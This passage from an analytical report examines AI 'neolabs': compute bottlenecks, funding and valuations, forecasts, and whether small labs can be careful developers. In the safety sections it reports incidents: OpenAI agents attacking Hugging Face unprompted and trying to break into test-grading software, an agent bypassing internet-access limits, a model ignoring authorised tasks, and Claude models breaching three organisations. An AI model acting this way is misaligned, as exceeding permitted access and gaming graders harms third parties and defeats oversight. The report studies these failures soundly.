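Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected wages, headcount, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are easy to swap, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee.

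They did, and on this measure σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. But models also grew enormously, and an experiment large enough to be informative about frontier models in 2016 would be too small in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version that counts near-frontier experiments, whose price rose faster than wages, instead of raw compute. In this version σ is −0.10, which is impossible under the theory but not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

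The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The second version's closer fit is weak evidence for it, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption puts the same figures on both sides of their second equation and fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. They warn that the second version could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

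The first version isn't robust either. When they calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but by their own definition, a σ below 1 means that compute and labour are complements.

Research labor and computing power seem more likely to be complements for a lab looking for a new method, because the transformer's advantage was modest in small tests and grew with scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers need fewer large experiments if they can extrapolate from small ones. A lab much better at this than its rivals could do more with its agents.

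METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, or of anything else, would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also has more research compute than almost anyone, so a lab with a tenth as much could already be held back by a bottleneck that Anthropic has not reached.

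### Who gets the best agents

The models behind Anthropic's speed-up are not on sale. The Indian Express reports that they include three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. A small lab has to use older public models unless it can build its own. In April, Epoch AI expected frontier companies to gain from running more of the best AIs on their own research, and warned that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. At the time, it called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". METR's later finding suggests the gains have become large.

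How much a private model matters depends on σ. It nearly doubles the large firm's lead in the table if the inputs are substitutes, but makes almost no difference if they are complements, because then both labs already have more labour than their experiments can use.

How far recursive self-improvement could go depends on the same question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that, once AI does all the research, growth in AI labour would more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. It judges that gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for runaway progress, although newer systems are probably getting close, and it calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. If AI labour can substitute for compute, runaway progress would probably start at the firm with the best agents and carry it further ahead. That fits FutureSearch's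 view that investors in neolabs are betting against runaway progress. If labour and compute are complements, more AI labour alone probably wouldn't cause runaway progress, and a small lab would remain about tenfold behind.

A small lab could reverse this if its own idea led to a much better AI researcher than anyone else had. If labour and compute are substitutes, its agents would have to do about 12 times as much work per chip to match the large firm in the example. If they are complements, the lab could not catch up by improving its agents alone. It would also need more compute or a method that uses less of it.

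## How new labs raise money, and what has become of them

A lab of fifty people with good agents still needs a large computer, and most neolabs have no customers to pay for one. Investors pay instead, sometimes a billion dollars before the lab has published anything. Their money has kept dozens of labs independent so far, but several earlier labs that relied on investors ended up working for Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

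### How many labs, and how much money

The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion in total, Singh reports. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that specialises in AI, counts more than 40 that have raised over $40 billion. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion raised since 2024, according to a Chinese translation of its analysis in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

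The Economist's and Leonis's figures both average about $790 million per lab, and Radical's about $1 billion. So the totals differ mainly because the lists include different companies. Leonis includes companies working on humanoid robots, drug discovery, military systems and video generation, and it covers China as well as the United States and Europe. Radical attributes only $15 billion to neolabs that pursue general intelligence.

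The narrower figure is more relevant to transformative AI. SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs have together raised about $18 billion, and SSI raised nearly half of that. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, not much less than all 119 labs on Leonis's list have raised since 2024.

Radical and Leonis invest in start-ups, so they have some reason to want the category to look large. Radical also co-led Discovery Loop's first funding round. Leonis is more sceptical than its interests would suggest, and notes that only 16 of its 119 labs have disclosed any revenue.

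Most of the money is very recent, so few of these labs have had time to succeed or fail. According to Radical, neolabs raised around $25 billion in two quarters, nearly five times what OpenAI and Anthropic together raised before ChatGPT came out.

### How investors price a lab that sells nothing

Leonis compares neolabs with biotech companies, which also spend years on research before they have anything to sell. Investors can revalue a biotech company after each phase of its clinical trials, because a regulator sets the tests and the results are comparable. Neolabs have no such sequence, so investors judge a lab by its founders' careers, the researchers who agree to join, the compute it has secured and the internal test results it chooses to share. They also look at how fast its valuation has risen, which is circular because their own enthusiasm raised it.

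Founders' reputations can be enough for a first round. Jeff Dean's team raised money for Discovery Loop with a pitch deck that included slides on their background and past work, which Radical Ventures reproduced. Ben Spector, a doctoral student who co-founded Flapping Airplanes, had no traditional deck and no plans to make money soon, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. His lab had 11 employees in January 2026, when it raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. UA.News reported that it raised another $1 billion nine months later, at a valuation of $6 billion.

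Even when labs have revenue, it doesn't explain their valuations well. Leonis compares Mistral, a French developer with about $400 million of annual revenue, with Skild, a robotics lab with $30 million. Both have a valuation of $14 billion, which is 35 times Mistral's revenue and more than 450 times Skild's. Investors may have good reasons to expect Skild to grow faster.

A high valuation also helps a lab hire. Suppose it wants to offer a researcher shares worth $25 million, to compete with a large firm's pay. At a valuation of $500 million, the other owners would give up 5 per cent of the company, but at $5 billion they would give up only 0.5 per cent. The researcher's arrival then helps to justify the valuation. Leonis therefore treats valuation as something a neolab needs for its work, like compute. It estimates that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead the training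 of a model near the frontier.

This works only while new recruits believe in the company's valuation. If someone joins at a valuation of $40 billion, their shares won't gain much value unless the company becomes enormous. Flapping Airplanes tries to avoid competing for the same recruits by hiring people who would otherwise start a doctorate or join a trading firm. One of its first 11 employees was an 18-year-old high-school student.

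Announced totals can overstate the cash a company has, because investors sometimes pay in instalments and hold back the later ones until the company meets a condition. SoftBank, for example, made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI depend on OpenAI's restructuring. In biotech, clinical trials provide natural conditions. A neolab and its investors would have to agree on what counts as partial progress towards superintelligence, which is much harder. In practice, separate funding rounds seem to serve the same purpose.

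### Investors that also sell the compute

Compute typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, according to Radical, and the companies that sell it are among the biggest investors in neolabs. Leonis looked at 119 labs and found that Nvidia was a shareholder in 34, more than any venture firm. Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop and has a long-term agreement to supply it with cloud computing, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised on the deal. Google has invested in Ineffable Intelligence and is its cloud partner. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that one of Ineffable's new co-founders, who came from a venture firm that had invested in the company, helped to arrange the Google deal.

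A supplier can afford to pay more for a lab's shares than an ordinary investor can. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a lab, the lab spends $600 million of it on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia earns a 70 per cent gross margin on the sale. Nvidia gets $420 million back and keeps its shares, whereas a venture firm that paid the same price would have only the shares. The advantage is smaller if the lab would have bought the hardware anyway, but it makes Nvidia's investments, including the one in SSI, weaker evidence that a lab's research is good.

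Labs have a good reason to accept these investors. Radical thinks that several years of guaranteed compute is now harder to get than capital, and that a lab with it could outpace a richer lab without it. But founders who leave Google to work independently may still need Google's compute to run their experiments.

### What each round costs the owners

When a lab sells new shares, the earlier owners' share of the company shrinks. This is called dilution:

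share sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Humans&, a start-up that wants to build AI to help people work together, raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4.48 billion. Mint doesn't specify whether that valuation includes the $480 million. The new investors got about 10.7 per cent of the company if it does, and about 9.7 per cent if it doesn't.

After one round that sells 10.7 per cent of the company, the earlier owners hold 89.3 per cent. After four such rounds, they hold 0.893⁴, or about 64 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other first rounds and treats every valuation as post-money. Its figures come from GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025) and Kahn.

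| Lab | Money raised | Valuation | Share sold | Earlier owners' share after four such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans& | $480 million | $4.48 billion | 10.7% | 64% |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | $4.65 billion | 14.0% | 55% |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion | $12 billion | 16.7% | 48% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $5 billion | 22.0% | 37% |

Shares for new staff dilute the owners further. If Humans& also set aside 5 per cent of the company for recruits in each round, its earlier owners would have about 50 per cent left instead of 64 per cent after four rounds.

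Founders can therefore keep a large part of a lab through several rounds, but rounds of this size don't buy much compute by frontier standards. Four rounds of $480 million would bring in $1.92 billion, which would cover less than six weeks of Anthropic's compute spending at its average rate in the first half of 2026. To raise much more, Humans& would have to sell a bigger share or get a higher price. SSI got a high price in 2025, when it raised $2 billion for about 6 per cent of the company.

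### Thinking Machines and Reflection AI

Mira Murati's Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October and disappointed people who had expected more for the money, according to Verdict. Thinking Machines co-founder Andrew Tulloch left that month for Meta, which had tried and failed to buy the company. Two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026. Стаценко claims in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team has now left, though that figure is uncertain. Losing three founders in four months is a lot for a company whose valuation depended on its founders.

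Thinking Machines tried and failed to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion in late 2025, and was back in talks by September 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, gives the terms as $5–6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia providing about half. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor that had briefed its own backers. The first version of The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the sum at $1 billion or more. Many other outlets repeated that figure without noticing the update, so a total based on their reports could understate this round by a factor of five. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that the deal was close but not complete in early November.

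Thinking Machines' models improved over the same period but remained far below the frontier. Its first model, Inkling, scores about 25 on the current scale of the Artificial Analysis index. Inkling 2 Small, launched on 6 November, scored 31, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. In October, fifth place on the index required a score of 54. The company admits that the new model is wordy and sometimes misuses its tools.

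So investors were discussing more than three times the previous valuation for a lab that had lost founders and ranked far below the leaders. They may be paying for the gigawatt of Nvidia systems it expects from 2027, or for a good business in customising models, which wouldn't need the best model. Either way, Thinking Machines now appears to be taking the grow-first route, having started several years after OpenAI and Anthropic.

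Reflection AI, which the former DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded in 2024, has added staff faster than hardware, growing from about 60 people in autumn 2025 to about 230 now. It is unclear how much money it has raised. FutureSearch counts a March 2026 round at a $25 billion pre-money valuation, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) mentions only talks to raise $2.5 billion at that valuation. Without that round, Reflection would have raised about $2.1 billion instead of $4.6 billion.

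Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection rents computers in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. It pays $150 million a month, compared with $1.25 billion a month for Anthropic's deal with SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). If the lease runs until the end of 2029, Reflection will pay about $6.3 billion, more than it has raised, even by the higher count. But since October either side has been able to end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to TechBriefly (2026). Reflection therefore avoids commitments like Anthropic's, which could ruin a company whose sales fell short. It also has much less security, because SpaceX has its own AI models to train and Reflection might have only three months to find another supplier in a market where Anthropic orders more than a year ahead.

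Reflection trained Beam on the rented chips. The reinforcement-learning stage alone used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection AI、501BのオープンウェイトAI「Beam」。アメリカがオープンウェイトモデルで中国勢に対抗* (2026). Reflection compares Beam with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and concedes that Beam trails some larger open models, such as Kimi K3. Beam activates 23 billion parameters at a time, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.2, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Beam should therefore be cheaper to run.

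In mid-October Reflection published Beam's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, along with some of its training recipes (Deutscher 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Anyone can now run Beam without paying Reflection, so the company needs customers who want more than the model. Those customers may include governments, since Reflection is part of an American-brokered project to build AI for South Korea. That could become a decent business, but so far Reflection has shown that a young lab can catch up with the better Chinese open models, which falls far short of building transformative AI first.

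### Discovery Loop and AMI Labs

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 and founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. On 2 December the company announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round, its first substantial investment, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. The investors included venture firms, Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

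Discovery Loop has not disclosed its valuation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, cites an August report that put it at about $10 billion. By September the company was seeking more money at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. If both reports are right, the company was seeking five times its August valuation within weeks, while it was still hiring its first team.

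Discovery Loop is a test of whether a few people with agents can do the work of many. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports that the company's 43 staff have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He also claims that each person is at least ten times as productive as the team has seen elsewhere, and that the company already runs experiments on a scale comparable with that of much larger organisations. He doesn't explain how he measured productivity or how much the loops improved anything, so they could include a few large gains or none. A fairer test will come when outsiders can use the results, which only a small group of companies has seen so far.

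AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was four months old. LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, so he builds world models instead. Meta was planning to work with the company before he left, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. AMI has plenty of time if he is right about language models, but if he is wrong, the money it raised is only enough to run SSI's larger rivals for roughly a week.

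 Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1.35 billion a week.

### Labs that ended up inside larger firms

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind was then a London start-up a little over three years old, with a small research staff, no significant product and the aim of building general intelligence. The sale gave its researchers access to Google's computers and spared them from raising money, and two years later their program beat Lee Sedol at Go. The sale worked very well for research, but it also made an independent lab part of one of the largest companies in the world, and DeepMind now works on Google's commercial models.

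Since 2024 large firms have often preferred the reverse acqui-hire, in which they hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology without buying the company:

- **Inflection.** In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, less than half of what Inflection had raised, though the investors kept their stakes in what was left.
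- **Adept.** In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues. Adept explained that building its own general models would have taken too much attention away from its product and into fundraising.
- **Character.AI.** In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start it. The remaining company planned to rely more on other developers' models.

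All three companies survived in some form, but they lost the people who were supposed to build their frontier models. Investors can still do reasonably well from such deals, and Leonis argues that the value of a good team limits their losses. Radical, however, warns that some deals leave investors with little, that regulators are paying more attention, and that most of the obvious buyers already have a lab.

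Radical nevertheless makes a sale or reverse acqui-hire its base case for a neolab. In its optimistic case, the company follows Anthropic to the frontier, and in its pessimistic case, the lab runs out of money while its staff leave for much higher pay. The base case is striking because Radical invests in neolabs and wants more of them to approach it. It suggests that a founder who stays small to avoid the commercial race may well end up strengthening one of the firms winning it.

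The researchers don't always stay. Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI. Radical counts more than 40 neolab founders who came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch has forecast how six neolabs will develop. The table shows its median forecast for each question, with its 10th to 90th percentile range in brackets. "Never" means FutureSearch gives the lab at least a 10 per cent chance of never reaching the frontier.

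| Lab | Compute at end of 2028, gigawatts | Total capital raised by end of 2028 | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | $12.5 billion ($8 billion to $34 billion) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | $7.6 billion ($3 billion to $18 billion) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | $8.8 billion ($2 billion to $25 billion) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
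| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | $4.5 billion ($1.1 billion to $15 billion) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | $6.5 billion ($0.8 billion to $30 billion) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | $2.6 billion ($1 billion to $9 billion) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

The six compute medians add up to about 1.7 gigawatts, a sixth of what OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for. But FutureSearch doesn't treat compute as decisive. It expects Reflection to reach the frontier slightly before Thinking Machines, with less than a seventh of Thinking Machines' compute. It attributes Reflection's early date to its open models, which make it easy to see when the lab has reached the frontier.

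The dates also depend on the definition of a frontier model, which requires a lab that releases models to enter the top five on a recognised index. FutureSearch acknowledges that a text-based index would miss most of what AMI is trying to do, and that Ineffable's date is late partly because its approach will take a long time to produce anything an index can measure. LeCun or Silver could make an important discovery years before their labs meet this definition.

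FutureSearch also helped produce the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. A forecaster who finds that plausible will naturally think the leading labs are hard to catch. FutureSearch's judgement that the neolabs have little chance of competing for AGI therefore shouldn't count as independent support for fast timelines.

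Some of the funding forecasts already look dated. Discovery Loop's seed round took it past the low end of its forecast range, and if Thinking Machines completes its $5 billion round, it will have over $7 billion two years before the deadline. More money would make an earlier frontier model somewhat more likely, but the date ranges are so wide that neither round changes them much.

### Whether one success can pay for the rest

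Investors don't need most neolabs to succeed. Radical expects most won't reach the frontier, but argues that one that reaches it "may justify the entire portfolio". OpenAI and Anthropic show that a new lab can become valuable enough to do so.

Whether investing in a new lab pays off depends on the price investors pay. Leonis imagines a superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion, the same as SSI in 2025, that needs another $15 billion before it sells anything. If the lab is eventually worth $100 billion, an investor who buys in today makes about 2.5 times their money after dilution. An investor in a $1 billion lab that needs only $300 million more makes about 87 times their money if that lab reaches the same value.

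Suppose an investor puts equal sums into 40 labs and loses everything on 39 of them. The remaining lab has to return 40 times the investment for the investor to break even. On Leonis's figures, the $1 billion lab would do that if it became worth about $46 billion. The $32 billion lab would have to reach about $1.6 trillion, close to Anthropic's value in November 2026, and would probably need far more than $15 billion to get there. So Radical's argument holds up well for investors who invest early at low valuations, but is much weaker for those who buy into SSI or Thinking Machines at today's prices.

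Some investors want more than a financial return. Nvidia sells chips to the labs it backs, and the British government's Sovereign AI fund, which owns part of Ineffable, presumably wants Britain to have a leading lab. Leonis places 60 of its 119 labs, with about 60 per cent of the money, in a group whose research is so expensive and slow to pay off that governments may be more natural backers than venture firms.

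The portfolio argument is also of little use to the people who run the labs, because an investor can back 40 labs and be content if one succeeds, but a founder has only one. Investors may therefore fund a lab's straight shot even if they expect that lab to fail.

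## Which kind of developer is likelier to be careful

An investor in forty labs can lose only the money invested, but if one of those labs built a superintelligence and lost control of it, people with no stake in the lab would suffer too. So everyone has an interest in how careful the lab is. Supporters of growing first and supporters of staying small both claim that their route produces more careful developers.

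### Commercial pressure

SSI has no launch dates or customers, so it can spend an extra six months on safety without losing sales. Amodei (2026), who heads SSI's largest rival, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI more dangerous. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, also argued that competition makes it harder for developers to put safety first.

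In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own.

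This shows that large firms can weaken their promises, but Anthropic's new condition is about rivals, and SSI has rivals too. SSI may even have more reason to hurry. If another company builds superintelligence first, Anthropic will still have a business, whereas SSI will have spent its investors' money on a product that somebody else already sells.

Large firms did slow down later in the year, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI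 pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of Amodei's announcement, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment are not good enough by then. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

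A delay that no incident forced is better evidence of restraint than a pause after an attack. But Anthropic announced its delay soon after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and eleven days after its stock-market debut, when it was in a good position to wait. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), so investors evidently didn't panic, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

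SSI has no comparable record. It has no release to withhold, and outsiders would probably not know if it had stopped a training run.

Commercial success may also help a careful firm influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims that once a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. His account is hard to check, but a lab that hires a few dozen people and publishes nothing can't have much influence of this kind.

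### Learning from faults

Patel offered Sutskever two comparisons in support of wide use. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and serious bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. Patel saw no reason why superintelligence should be different.

One of the worst known faults of 2026 occurred in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to break into the software that graded the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

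At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The agents were working in the developers' own tests, so customers did not discover these faults. The incidents show that a lab can cause harm without releasing anything, but not that it needs products to learn what its systems might do. SSI could have a similar accident if it gave capable agents tools and a route to the internet.

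It is unclear whether SSI would have found out about a similar incident. If its agents attacked another company, the victim might notice, as Hugging Face did. Faults that stay inside the lab are harder to detect, because only its own staff and monitoring software can catch them. OpenAI and Anthropic have more people to investigate, but they also run far more agents. A large staff also doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure, since Anthropic's first breach went undisclosed for at least three months.

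Disclosure is harder to predict. SSI would lose no sales by admitting to an accident, but a full explanation might reveal how its system works. OpenAI had little chance of keeping its incident quiet once Hugging Face had gone public and started looking for the attacker. Anthropic's disclosure is somewhat better evidence of openness, although it came after OpenAI's incident had drawn attention to the problem. Legal duties to report accidents could determine whether a secretive lab discloses them.

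Outside testers can help before an accident happens. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. OpenAI has promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, though Zvi calls its new evaluators only "somewhat embedded". Nvidia has looked closely at SSI's research, but it did so as an investor and supplier, which doesn't replace a safety evaluation.

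Patel's comparison with aircraft also has a limit. Engineers can learn from a crash because it destroys only one aircraft, but if a superintelligence escaped its developer's control, there might be no second attempt. Developers therefore have good reason to find faults in weaker systems first, and large firms have far more experience of doing so.

### Security with fifty people

A careful developer also has to stop other people stealing its model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND define five levels of security by the attackers that each should keep out:

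1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks.
3. Criminal groups and insiders.
4. Leading state hackers carrying out routine operations.
5. The most capable states carrying out their highest-priority operations.

A superintelligence would be worth a state's best effort to steal, so its developer would need the fifth security level. Nevo and colleagues thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

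They also recommend limiting the number of people with access to the weights, which is easier in a small lab. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or letting a thief in. With 50 such people, the chance of a theft is about 5 per cent a year. With 5,000, it is over 99 per cent. A large firm would not give everyone access, but even with 200 people the chance would be 18 per cent.

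But a small lab has few people to spare for security. Keeping one guard or analyst on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, or about 8 per cent of a staff of fifty. Protection also strains a small lab's budget more if it costs roughly the same for every developer. If it cost $270 million a year, SSI would spend a tenth of its annual budget on it, assuming it spread its $8 billion over three years. Anthropic would spend about 0.4 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

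SSI can rely on the companies that supply its computers to protect the buildings and machines, but it would still have to protect its own software and accounts and decide whom to trust. Anthropic, with a hundred times the staff, delayed its next model partly because it wanted better security for the weights. That suggests fifty people would struggle to protect an equally valuable model without a lot of help.

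Safety research depends less clearly on staff size, because large firms publish some of their methods and small labs can copy them. But many of these methods, such as reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, were designed for language models. If SSI's system works differently, it may need new methods, and SSI would have to develop them with very few people.

A lab with no customers can choose a design because it is easier to control. Singh describes two small organisations with that aim. Conjecture has studied systems with limited abilities that reason in ways people can follow, and the non-profit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before they use a system. Neither approach has yet produced a frontier model, so it is unclear how much capability these designs would give up.

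### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published its latest ratings in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. In the table, a score of 4 is an A. "Existential safety" covers preparation for systems that might escape human control.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
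|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The developers with the strongest models got the best grades from the Future of Life Institute, and two much smaller ones, DeepSeek and Mistral, got the worst. But Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic and did much worse, so size can't be the main explanation. Anthropic's founders cared about safety from the start, which may matter more. The institute collected its evidence before 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the accidents that became public in July or the pauses that followed.

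The list includes none of the neolabs. A secretive lab with no product would be hard to grade anyway, because 19 of the 37 indicators concern information sharing or current harms. Even if its private precautions were excellent, it would do badly on information sharing, and there would be little to assess on current harms.

A published safety framework normally sets out which abilities would be dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The promise on SSI's website that safety will stay ahead of capabilities includes none of these details. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that little is known about SSI beyond its funding. SSI's precautions may be strict, but outsiders can't verify that.

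Reflection AI is easier to check in one respect, because it has published Beam's weights and anyone can test the model without permission. Outsiders still can't see how Reflection handles models it hasn't released, and the company can't recall Beam if somebody finds a dangerous fault.

### Adding another competitor

Even a careful lab might make the world less safe by joining the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple model. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's s.

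Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all of them start with the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than watching a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

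se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and three others, worked out from the paper's formulas.

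| What teams know | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Their own capability | 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |

In the last row, extra teams make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. This happens only if differences in capability matter much more than any advantage from cutting safety.

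Armstrong and colleagues also find that disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and that sharing such knowledge can make a hostile race more dangerous. This is a point in favour of SSI's secrecy, but they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Their main suggestion for reducing the number of teams is to encourage mergers. On that view, Google may make the race safer by absorbing a neolab, even if the neolab's founders wanted to stay independent.

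Several assumptions make the model a poor guide to actual numbers. In the model, every team draws its capability from the same range, whereas SSI has perhaps a tenth of the leaders' research compute. Another neolab with little chance of winning probably gives Anthropic less reason to hurry than another competitor as strong as OpenAI would. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but real developers can cause serious accidents before anyone has won. The model's teams also choose their safety level only once, with no regulator and no chance to learn.

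A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected to another assumption, that safety only slows a team down, because teams may need some safety to make an AI that works in the real world. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this objection, since a model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. This commercial incentive is weaker for a lab without customers.

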